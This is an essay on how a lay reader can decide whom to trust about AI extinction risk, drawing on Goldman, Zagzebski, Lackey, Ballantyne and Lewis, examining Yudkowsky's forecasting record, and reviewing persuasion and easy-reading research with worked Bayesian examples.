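The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig had made trust in experts look blind. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice could have good reasons to trust one of two experts who contradict each other, and examines five sources of evidence. Suppose the accountant returns to the library to hear the self-taught writer debate a computer science professor who says the danger from superintelligence is remote.

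Goldman separates esoteric statements, which a novice can't check, from exoteric ones, which she can. "Training on hard tasks produces something like wants" is esoteric to an accountant. But she can notice that a professor answers each of a self-taught writer's points while the writer passes over several of the professor's. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and counts it as indirect evidence of expertise, because a person who knows a subject well can usually meet objections to his view. He is wary of smooth delivery, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. A self-taught writer who argues in public for a living, or a professor used to lecturing, may therefore look better in a debate than his knowledge warrants.

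**Agreement by other experts.** The accountant may learn that the professor's department agrees with him, or that thousands of people online agree with the writer. Goldman warns against counting heads, and his example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the professor X, his supporter Y and the claim that the danger is remote H. X's opinion supports H to the extent that he would be more likely to hold it if H were true:

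P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

To add Y's opinion, she multiplies by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

Suppose a reader is undecided about whether the danger from AI is remote, and a professor is three times as likely to call it remote if it is than if it isn't. His opinion raises her confidence that the danger is remote from 50 to 75 per cent. An equally reliable colleague who reached the same view independently raises it to 90. But if the second person is a former student who would repeat the professor's view 80 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, the second likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, and her confidence stays at 75.

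The same arithmetic applies to readers who learned about AI from Yudkowsky and agree with him. Their agreement adds evidence if they looked for flaws he had missed and would have stopped agreeing with him had they found any. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady thinks that agreement can count as evidence even when it isn't independent, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if a follower chose his guru carefully, that choice would seem to be some evidence that the guru is worth following. How independent the worried AI experts are of one another is a separate question.

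**Appraisal by people who certify experts.** Goldman treats a degree, a post or an accreditation as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. The professor's doctorate shows that other computer scientists judged him competent in their field. The writer has no such certificate, though someone who does may have endorsed him. How much either kind of approval should count depends on the judgement of whoever gave it.

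**Interests and biases.** If only one of the two has a reason to distort the truth, the accountant should prefer the other. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The professor might consult for an AI company, and the writer might live on book sales and donations from people he has frightened. The accountant can often discover such interests without knowing any computer science. A bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for her to detect, because the people she would ask have it too.

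Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A statement that only experts can assess when it is made may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, the accountant can't judge what the professor and the writer say about superintelligence, but she could check what each predicted ten years ago about what computers would be doing by now.

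Goldman's last source also helps explain why credentials deserve trust. If people with proven records train others, their trainees probably have some of the same ability, and the proven experts can vouch for people they didn't train. A medical degree carries weight partly because earlier doctors visibly cured people. No one's qualifications rest on a similar record of predicting how a superintelligence would behave, so a degree gives the professor less of an advantage on that question than on how present systems work.

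Goldman's list is useful, but each item takes some skill to apply. The accountant has to tell a good rebuttal from a confident one and know which past predictions were difficult. Goldman gives no formula for combining the sources, and he concludes that novices are often in a daunting position.

### Whether an expert's judgement should replace one's own

Suppose the accountant does settle on the professor. She could add his opinion to her own impressions or let it replace them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons about a question once she has good grounds to think that following the authority will bring her to the truth more often than working things out herself.

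Huemer's two devices show why deference is attractive. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the professor is right 80 per cent of the time and the accountant 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions, they will both be right on about 48 and disagree on about 44. The professor will be right in about 32 of those disagreements and the accountant in about 12. If she always follows him, she gets about 80 right. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 70, because she can't tell which disagreements she is right about.

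Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that replacement leaves a person without a defence against a bad authority. Suppose a doctor who has always been right prescribes ten times the usual dose of a drug. The patient's own knowledge of the usual dose should alarm her, but under Zagzebski's rule she has set that knowledge aside. A defender could reply that such an outrageous instruction shows the doctor was no authority, but the patient can recognise it as outrageous only by using the reasons she was supposed to have replaced. Lackey prefers to treat an expert as an adviser, whose opinion is evidence to weigh with whatever else the listener knows.

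Lackey's objection is strongest in extreme cases, but most disagreements with an expert are ordinary, and in those the arithmetic supports Zagzebski's view. Advice is probably still the better model for the accountant, provided she gives her own impressions little weight on technical points and more on matters she can judge, such as whether a speaker has contradicted himself.

Weatherson rejects the idea that a person's own judgement replaces the evidence behind it, and argues that the idea leads to a regress. The person would have to form a new judgement based on the first, which would then replace the first, and so on until the person had no evidence left.

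A defender could answer that a rational person's later judgements would simply repeat the first. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When he gives a team a probability *x*, the right figure is

*y* = *x* + sin(2π*x*)/50

If he feels 80 per cent sure, he should therefore drop to about 78. But 78 is now his judgement, so the same correction takes him to about 76, and so on. The correction leaves only 0, 50 and 100 per cent unchanged, although the right figure for a strong team against a weak one is clearly high but below 100. Weatherson thinks he should go back to the evidence about the teams.

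This result concerns a person's own judgement, not an expert's, so it doesn't refute Zagzebski. It also doesn't help the accountant much, because she never had the evidence in a form she could use. But it does count against anyone who understands the evidence on AI and discards it in favour of counting opinions.

### Trespassing

People with credentials also judge matters outside their fields, which Ballantyne (2019) calls "epistemic trespassing". He thinks that interdisciplinary research has made trespassing ubiquitous and that recognising this should make people more modest. A common example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted vitamin C.

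In *Mind the guardrails*, the philosophers Levy and Varley define a trespasser more widely, as anyone who lacks expertise in a subject and gives an opinion from their own assessment of the evidence. A self-taught writer on AI risk fits this definition unless his years of study have made him an expert. Levy and Varley think that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers allow, by showing that they have relevant skills and evidence. But trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking existing opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. By this test, a writer who answers the best specialists in detail is in a better position than one who dismisses them as a herd.

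A machine learning professor who judges whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity may also be going beyond his field. The answer depends partly on how training works, which he knows, and partly on conflict, economics and the analogy with evolution, which he may never have studied. Few people are expert in all of these, so almost anyone who answers the whole question goes beyond their expertise.

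Outsiders can still do some useful work without trespassing. Ballantyne notes that Socrates exposed leading Athenians by drawing out their contradictions, and that spotting an inconsistency may not require expertise in the subject. The accountant could spot one if the professor called a system too stupid to be dangerous and later praised it for outperforming his colleagues.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The charge of trespassing assumes that a subject belongs to a particular group. If computer scientists claimed the future of AI as their own subject, they could dismiss a critic as an intruder without showing that they knew more about it than the critic did.

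### What credentials may fail to show

Smith's question leads to one of the main replies to the case for credentials, which is that a credential may certify the wrong skill. On Goldman's account, a credential shows mastery of what the certifiers think fundamental, and a doctorate in machine learning usually rewards building and testing systems. The doctorate is good evidence that someone can judge some steps in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, such as whether engineers can predict a system's behaviour from its numbers, but poor evidence that they can judge who would win a conflict between humanity and a machine that can think thousands of times faster.

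Credentials may lag behind a new field, which is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's lack of a degree in alignment. The defence grows weaker as universities take up the subject. Any crank who claims to have founded a new science can make the same defence, so it doesn't help a layperson tell cranks from pioneers.

The third complaint is that credentials may protect a profession's interests. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found the expertise of mental health professionals very much in doubt, even though the profession is devoted to credentials. Goldman adds that researchers competing for money may exaggerate how well the evidence supports their findings, especially to outsiders. Computer science departments train people for AI companies and benefit when the field grows, which gives them some reason to understate a danger that might halt it. But researchers who work on the danger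 also compete for money, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

All of these replies reduce the professor's advantage without making the writer any more reliable. If the accountant can infer little about someone's understanding of superintelligence from whether they have a doctorate, she is left with two strangers who contradict each other. Huemer would then have her suspend judgement, while Goldman would have her find out how often each of them has been right before.

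## The case for trusting people by their record

Goldman suggests checking a speaker's old claims against what happened. This takes patience but no knowledge of computer science, and it holds a professor and a man without a high-school diploma to the same standard. It should also suit rationalists, who already value stated probabilities and public bets. Yet they disagree sharply about how good their own founder's record is, and that disagreement grew partly out of an older one about when an amateur may overrule the experts.

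### Modesty and its exceptions

Epistemic modesty means moving one's belief towards the view of the relevant experts, whatever one thinks of the arguments. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a strict version in which a person's own conviction counts for no more than any other equally able person's.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. After sharing all their evidence about one tree, Adam is 80 per cent sure it is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. A stranger who knows only this should say 60 per cent, since he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60 as well. They are equally likely to have missed something, and if Adam nudges the figure towards his own impression, he counts that impression twice. When more judges make independent guesses, the typical error of their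 average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as a single one. Where specialists exist, Lewis compares the amateur to a sundial and the specialist to an atomic clock, because someone who has read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial.

Amateurs often object that a particular group of experts is biased. Lewis and Huemer both ask why the amateur would be less biased. An amateur who thinks he has found evidence that the experts overlooked can publish it and see whether they change their minds.

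As a commenter pointed out, if a woman is 95 per cent sure of something and an equally good judge with entirely separate evidence is 94.9 per cent sure, simple averaging would lower her confidence, even though she has just learned of new evidence on her side. The rule works best for people who, like Adam and Beatrice, have seen the same evidence.

Yudkowsky took the other side in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He advises readers to look at how an institution works and ask whether anyone inside it gains by getting the answer right, though he doesn't claim that amateurs can usually beat experts. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that even insiders who know a critic is right may find it difficult to act on that knowledge. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky expects this kind of analysis to help mostly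 by breaking people's blind trust in institutions, and he also warns against the opposite error.

In the comments on his own essay, Lewis replied that Yudkowsky's position requires expert bodies to fail fairly often and outsiders to be able to tell when they have. A good record of spotting such failures would be the best evidence for both, but the two sides also disagreed about Yudkowsky's record. One commenter thought Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, while Lewis saw one big win, on AI, and little else. Another critic noted that Yudkowsky had admitted to an "amazing bet-losing capability", while the economist Bryan Caplan, who nearly always bets with the consensus, had won every time. Carl Shulman, whom this critic had also quoted against Yudkowsky, said that Yudkowsky had had striking successes but overestimated how often institutions go wrong.

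### The Bank of Japan

The book's most prominent success concerns Japanese monetary policy. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky recalls leaving Japan out of an estimate of economic growth because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. An imaginary economist asks whether he really thinks he knows better than the Bank of Japan, with trillions of dollars at stake. He says yes, and adds that reading economics blogs has taught him which bloggers know better, such as Scott Sumner. In 2013 the Bank, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, real GDP (a country's output after adjusting for inflation) then grew by 2.3 per cent, after a downward trend. Aaronson accepts in his review that the blogger was right and the Bank wrong.

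Six years later Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared this passage with official Japanese data. Apart from the fall during the global recession, he found no decline in real GDP before 2013. Real GDP grew by about 2 per cent that year, but he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The article Yudkowsky cited as an update dealt mainly with unemployment and gave no figures for real GDP. Barnett does not dispute Sumner's general view of monetary policy, but he objects that Yudkowsky repeatedly used the case as one of two main examples of knowing better than experts, and got it wrong.

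A reader who went over the same graphs was less sure that nothing had changed. This reader thought growth after 2013 might be slightly better than one would have guessed, but saw no jump as large as one would expect from correcting a mistake worth trillions. Japan's economy produces roughly five trillion dollars a year, so to lose two trillion in a decade it would have to run about 4 per cent below capacity throughout. Closing that gap in four years would add about one percentage point to growth each year. Another participant put real growth from 2013 to 2017 at about 1 per cent a year, so the new policy would have to account for nearly all of it. Sumner believed, on substantial evidence, that the policy had raised output for a time, but he found "trillions of dollars" excessive.

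Economists who know Japan well disagree about the rest. Kuroda's target was 2 per cent inflation, and by early 2016 Murphy (2016), in *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap*, was writing about the failure to reach it. Murphy had long believed that Japan's problem went beyond officials' stubborn refusal to do the obvious thing. Koichi Hamada, in Project Syndicate's *Japan's Giant of Central Banking*, credits Kuroda with dramatically strengthening the labour market.

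One defence of Yudkowsky is that his prediction was never tested, since low inflation shows that the Bank didn't do what he recommended. This may well be true, but then he can't count the case as a success, as he had done. The claim about falling output looks wrong, though the wider claim that the Bank was too cautious remains plausible.

Lewis had already called the example weak for a different reason, which is that Yudkowsky took the argument from a recognised authority, the economist Sumner. Yudkowsky did reject a central bank's judgment, but by choosing one expert over others, which is the problem Goldman set for his novice. Even if he chose well, the choice is better evidence that he can pick economists than that he understands economics.

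### Garfinkel's six examples

Nobody would rely on Yudkowsky for monetary policy, so his record on technology matters more. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, examined it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He had read papers and mailing lists from the early years of the movement and come away with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's forecasts than most people he knew had. He called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. The table lists five of the examples with defenders' replies.

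| What Yudkowsky held | Garfinkel's objection | Defenders' answer |
|---|---|---|
| In 1999, that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default wipe out humanity | It did not arrive | He was about twenty, and he has disowned everything he wrote before 2002 |
| In 2001, that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | No such AI appeared | He called the date a guess that depended on funding |
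| In 2008, that a small team with little computing power could build an AI that soon remade the world | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data | A sudden jump is still likely |
| By the early 2010s, that the probability of catastrophe was around 50 per cent | The arguments had important gaps | The arguments were sound, and 50 per cent may have been too low |
| In the mid-2010s, that theorems about consistent choice tell us how an advanced AI would behave | Later analysis found that they imply little about this | Critics misunderstood how he was using the theorems |

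The first two forecasts have clearly failed. In the third, the expectation that little computing power would be enough now looks wrong, and the predicted sudden jump is still an open question. The last two are disputes about the strength of an argument, so a reader can't score them without judging the argument herself, which relying on the record was supposed to make unnecessary.

Garfinkel's sixth example is that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky has disowned his early work, but Garfinkel reads his regret as mainly about failing to see how dangerous AI was. One participant wrote that disowning a prediction doesn't delete it from the record. Defenders answered that visibly learning from a mistake should count in a forecaster's favour, and pointed to a dialogue in which Yudkowsky brings up his 1999 forecasts and admits they were wrong.

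Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. After several days of argument, he added a concession to the post that he had not really defended this conclusion, because he had listed bad forecasts without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his part in founding it. He also said that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he would reword the one about sudden jumps and perhaps drop the one about the theorems. But he still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He rejected one critic's comparison of Yudkowsky's early forecast to a silly high-school essay, because few twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and start an organisation to prevent it, and because the forecast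 closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now.

The effect of the selection depends on how many forecasts there were to choose from. Suppose a careful forecaster's 90 per cent predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, and a reckless one's only 60 per cent. If a reader picks two of these predictions at random, both will have failed 1 time in 100 with the careful forecaster and 16 times in 100 with the reckless one, so two failures are strong evidence of recklessness. But a critic who searches through twenty predictions for two failures would find them about 61 per cent of the time in the careful forecaster's record, and almost always in the reckless one's. The evidence for recklessness then drops from 16:1 to about 1.6:1.

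Garfinkel's list is probably stronger than that, because he picked beliefs that seemed to have guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his life, though he admitted he wasn't sure he could defend describing them that way. A fair score would need every forecast Yudkowsky made, and every forecast made by the people a reader might trust instead. In the 2008 debate, for example, his opponent Robin Hanson better understood the importance of computing power and data, but praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

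### A pioneer's forecasts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident but objected strongly to Garfinkel's post. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone breaking new ground, and that people with no failures have usually made no bold claims. He argued that deference should help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky did well by that standard because the effective altruism movement had spent a decade moving in his direction. Ngo considered this much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

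It is some evidence, but many members got the idea from Yudkowsky himself. Garfinkel also distinguished whether someone is an unusually original thinker from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight, which Ngo's reply had treated as one question. The first person to take an idea seriously may be especially attached to it, and may have been early because he became confident before the evidence justified it. All else equal, Garfinkel would still defer a little more to pioneers.

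The size of the number affects decisions. In the same thread Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of someone deciding whether to pay for work against deadly pandemics. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50 per cent, the work keeps more than half its value. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, then let Yudkowsky's whole view of the problem guide a share of one's money and effort. Shah thought the size of that share would still matter a great deal. Setting it requires looking at the record or something like it.

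### When specialists do the scoring

In August 2023 an undergraduate argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky was frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. The post was mostly about philosophy, where events don't settle disputes, and compared what Yudkowsky had written about consciousness, decision theory and animals with what specialists say.

The clearest charge concerned philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without conscious experience. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky had written that the standard name for this position is epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness exists but has no effect on the physical world. The name is wrong because someone can believe both that zombies are possible and that consciousness moves our bodies.

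Yudkowsky replied in the comments, quoting a reference work to show that he had defined zombies correctly, which the author hadn't disputed. He said he had meant that these philosophers' reasoning leads to epiphenomenalism, not that they openly accept it. He also complained that the post attacked him personally before supporting the attacks, and declined to answer the rest of it.

A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought that Yudkowsky was mistaken about zombies and far too confident in general, but objected to parts of the post. The commenter called the mistake subtle and disputed the post's claim that no undergraduate would make it, which the post's author admitted was an exaggeration. The commenter also pointed out that although the view that animals lack consciousness is an extreme minority position, a serious philosopher, Peter Carruthers, defended it for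 years before changing his mind. The commenter thought the post was unfair about functional decision theory too, an account of rational choice that Yudkowsky developed with Soares. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz severely criticised a paper on the theory when he reviewed it for a journal, but still thought it publishable after revision. Soares and a professional philosopher later published a paper defending the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, which the commenter guessed rejects about 95 per cent of submissions.

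These corrections improve Yudkowsky's score, but they rely on doctorates, referees and rejection rates. When no event can show who was right, a reader who wants to score someone's past claims has to ask specialists, and so depends on credentials again.

### Deference to the founder

Garfinkel wrote his post partly because of reactions to "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity was virtually certain to die. The essay contained no substantial new arguments, yet it frightened many readers, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly the same effect if someone else had written it. He had even come across the idea that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person capable of thinking clearly about alignment. Evidently, some members of a community whose norm is to judge arguments on their merits were judging them by who made them.

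Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, as Garfinkel acknowledges. A defender pointed out that in his long list of reasons for expecting disaster, Yudkowsky calls for people who could have written it themselves without prompting, and that a field that waited for him would have a single bottleneck. One critic still thought that by presenting himself as the only responsible adult, Yudkowsky is telling people to defer to him, whatever else he says.

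It is reasonable for newcomers who can't assess the arguments to defer, as Hardwig recommends. But they do harm when they report a borrowed opinion as their own. Lewis continues the tree example to show how. Beatrice starts at 40 per cent, hears Adam's estimate of 80 and moves to 60. If Charlie, whose own impression is also 40, averages all three impressions, he should get about 53. But if Beatrice tells him 60 without mentioning that half of it is Adam's, he gets 60, and Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. Across a community, this can make one person's opinion look like a consensus. Members have tried to prevent it since at least 2008 by separating an "impression", formed from evidence one has checked oneself, from a "belief", which takes other people's views into account. This helps only if they say which one they are reporting.

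A defender of the community can also reply that Yudkowsky's essays mostly collect standard ideas, which anyone can judge on their merits. Garfinkel, for example, had met Bayes' theorem, the research on cognitive biases and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in college courses and popular books before he came across the rationalists. A reader who learned probability from the Sequences can check it against any textbook, and it would be just as true if Yudkowsky had been wrong about everything else. The reply covers much of what he teaches about reasoning, but not his estimate that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Readers can't check that estimate against a textbook, and it is the opinion on which they seem to have deferred to him most.

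### Forecasting what has never happened

People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against hundreds of results a year, but they can score a forecast of human extinction only if it fails, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Every extinction forecast scored so far has therefore failed, including any that were reasonable at the time, so those failures are a poor reason to dismiss the next one. This doesn't excuse the 1999 forecast, though, because the arrival of nanotechnology by 2010 was a separate claim that people could check, and it was false.

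The same method works for AI. The accountant at the library can't check the claim that a superintelligence would kill us, but she can ask the writer and the professor what each expects to see in the next two years that the other doesn't. If the writer says that systems trained on hard tasks will increasingly pursue goals nobody gave them, and the professor says they won't, she will learn something about both from what happens. If they disagree only about the disaster itself, no earlier result can help her decide whom to believe. Yudkowsky's theory leaves less to check than most because he thinks the decisive failure might appear only once a system is too strong to stop. He has also called it harmful to name particular years for AI's arrival, and has declined to turn his intuitions about timing into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. His refusals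 may be honest, but they leave readers with few predictions to check.

If she decides from his record that he is about twice as confident as he should be, his near-certainty of extinction becomes close to an even chance, which is still terrifying. If she gives his forecasts no weight, she is left with whatever she would have thought had she never heard him, because a forecaster's bad record isn't evidence that the opposite will happen. Garfinkel, who trusts Yudkowsky's estimates less than most of their mutual acquaintances do, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, and called that extremely high.

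## Whether a lay reader can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one

Yudkowsky wrote his rule for readers who can follow an argument and judge its steps, while Hardwig had in mind readers who can't. Most people who pick up a popular book on AI are somewhere in between. They can follow the sentences and notice a contradiction, but they would miss errors that a specialist would catch. A rationalist tells such readers to rely on their own judgement as far as they can. Huemer would answer that their judgement is too limited to be worth using. Both sides can accept the screening-off result, so their disagreement here is a factual one about how much more often sound arguments convince lay readers than unsound ones do.

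### The partly competent reader

An argument is sound, as the word is used here, if its reasoning and evidence are good, which makes its conclusion likely but not certain. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and someone offers an argument for it that is sound with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. An expert agrees with the argument with probability 0.9 if it is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. A lay reader finds it convincing with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.6 if it isn't. She reacts to quality, but a bad argument still convinces her more often than not.

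Before anyone reads the argument, the probability that it is sound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. A reader who can see for herself that it is sound should therefore put the claim at

P(true | sound) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

The expert reacts only to the argument's soundness, which she already knows, so she stays at 90 per cent whatever he thinks.

The lay reader knows only that the argument convinced her:

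P(sound | convinced) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

P(true | convinced) ≈ 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.1 ≈ 0.56

Reading the argument and finding it convincing should have moved her from 50 per cent to about 56. If she then learns that the expert agrees, she multiplies the 0.40 by 0.9 and the remaining 0.30 by 0.2:

P(sound | convinced, expert agrees) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

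If the expert agrees, the probability that the claim is true is 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 79 per cent. If the expert disagrees, the chance that the argument is sound falls to (0.40 × 0.1) / (0.40 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.8), or about 14 per cent. The probability that the claim is true then falls to about 21 per cent.

Someone who knew only that the expert agreed with the argument would be about 75 per cent confident. Reading the book has therefore raised the lay reader's confidence by four percentage points. The table shows how much larger the gain would be if bad arguments fooled her less often. Sound arguments convince every reader in the table 80 per cent of the time.

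| Share of unsound arguments that convince the reader | Her belief once convinced | If the expert agrees | If the expert disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 56 | 79 | 21 |
| 20 per cent | 74 | 86 | 37 |
| 2 per cent | 88 | 90 | 77 |
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Even a reader who sees through four bad arguments in five should lower her confidence from 74 to 37 per cent when the expert disagrees. Only someone who is almost never fooled can nearly ignore the expert. Yudkowsky's conditions allow for this, but a reader who remembers only the slogan may overestimate how well she spots bad arguments.

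The example assumes that the reader and the expert make mistakes independently, and that the expert is very good. Whether anyone is that good on superintelligence is a separate question. Psychologists can help with the first column.

### When arguments count and when credentials do

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recording that proposed making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The psychologists told half the students that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might come in ten years. They also told half that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and half that it was based on one by a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Half heard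 eight strong arguments, such as the claim that exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities, and half heard eight weak ones, such as the story that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post.

The table gives the students' average support for the exam. One point is roughly a standard deviation, and students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

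| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, Princeton professor | Strong arguments, high-school class | Weak arguments, Princeton professor | Weak arguments, high-school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points on average, and the professor raised it by about 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised it by about 0.3 and the professor by about 0.7.

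This looks encouraging for the rationalists. People who have a reason to care apparently judge the argument itself, and someone who is told that she and her children will die has as strong a reason as anyone. But she must first think that the disaster could happen in her lifetime. If it seems as remote to her as an asteroid strike, she is like the students who would have graduated long before the exam, and she is likely to rely on the speaker's credentials instead.

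The researchers chose the "strong" arguments by testing a pool of them on people beforehand and keeping those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts. The students in the main experiment therefore preferred arguments that people tend to like. They had no way to check whether exams had raised scores elsewhere, and an invented statistic would have persuaded them just as well. The experiment shows that interested listeners respond more to a message's content than to its source, but not that they respond to whether the content is true.

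The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The average was 6.8 among those told about the Princeton professor and 5.7 among those told about the high-school class. It was 7.6 among those who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones. The strength of the arguments affected the ratings more than the stated credential did. A self-taught writer can therefore win a listener's respect by arguing well, whether or not he is right.

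Having a personal stake in a question doesn't reliably make people judge arguments fairly either. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* says other tests of whether it does gave "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that a stake produces unbiased thinking only in people who have few existing ideas about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. If this is right, the newcomers most willing to hear out the case for AI doom also have the least knowledge to test it against.

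### Easy reading

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read scientific arguments that were easier or harder to understand. The easier arguments persuaded readers more, made them more confident in their own assessment and left them less inclined to turn to an expert. In one of the group's designs, the easy version replaced the hard version's many technical terms with familiar words. The underlying medical question was equally complicated in both, so readers of the easy version had no good reason to feel more able to settle it.

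The group later repeated the test with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes how 73 Germans of varied education read about a friend who wanted to know whether, say, eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each question came with an unedited article from either a popular outlet, such as the tabloid *Bild*, or a publication for medical professionals. The participants found both kinds credible. But after reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, felt surer that they understood the issue, and were less likely to think they needed an expert. Scharrer's team thinks that without jargon to remind them, readers of smooth prose forget how complicated a subject is.

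*Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, an article in Chemistry World, is sceptical of a study of 73 people that used a set of health claims and found a moderate effect, in a field where many results fail to replicate. It also doubts that laypeople would feel as confident about plate tectonics as about coffee and strokes.

Those were fair objections in 2017, and later work partly answers them. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reports an experiment in which 179 students from outside psychology watched animated summaries of four psychology papers. Half heard the original abstracts and half heard plain-language versions. On seven-point scales, the plain versions scored higher for trustworthiness (5.16 against 4.56) and for viewers' confidence that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). Warning some viewers about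 this bias in a four-and-a-half-minute video made no detectable difference. But viewers of the plain versions were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. The article also cites research in which a scientific style made a text more credible and easy wording did not.

Two more results from Scharrer's group are relevant to writers without credentials. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which easy texts were more persuasive even when they came from an obviously unreliable source. Its own experiment used 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy wording made them agree more with a text and trust its author more when the text fitted that belief, but had no effect when the text blamed the sun or the earth's orbit.

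*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses ice cream and chess to explain machine learning, and its readers are probably more confident in their judgment of it than they would be after reading a technical paper that made the same case. Going by the 2021 result, this should apply mainly to people who already suspected that AI was dangerous. Clear prose may not move those who find the idea absurd. An easy-to-read newspaper column arguing that superintelligence is a fantasy would have the same effect on people who already doubted the danger.

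### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks scholars have long exaggerated human gullibility. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reasons that if humans are reasonably well adapted, they shouldn't readily accept messages that harm them. He finds in the experimental literature that people check a message against what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and assess the arguments. His book *Not Born Yesterday* treats false confessions, wild rumours and quack medicine as errors in mechanisms that mostly work. His evidence includes the failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to the University of New England's summary of his talk, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*.

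If Mercier is right, the accountant at the library is better equipped than Huemer supposes. She has spent her life judging whether people know what they are talking about and mean her well, and she should use that skill on both the self-taught writer and the professor.

Failed propaganda shows that people are hard to persuade, but a reader can be hard to persuade without being discerning. Suppose another reader is ten times as stubborn as the one in the worked example, so that sound arguments convince her 8 per cent of the time and unsound ones 6 per cent. When an argument convinces her, she should still be only 56 per cent confident that it is sound, because the ratio between the two rates is the same. Mercier's case depends on people resisting false messages more than true ones. His account of how people weigh arguments is a reason to expect that, but election campaigns that change few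 votes are not evidence for or against it.

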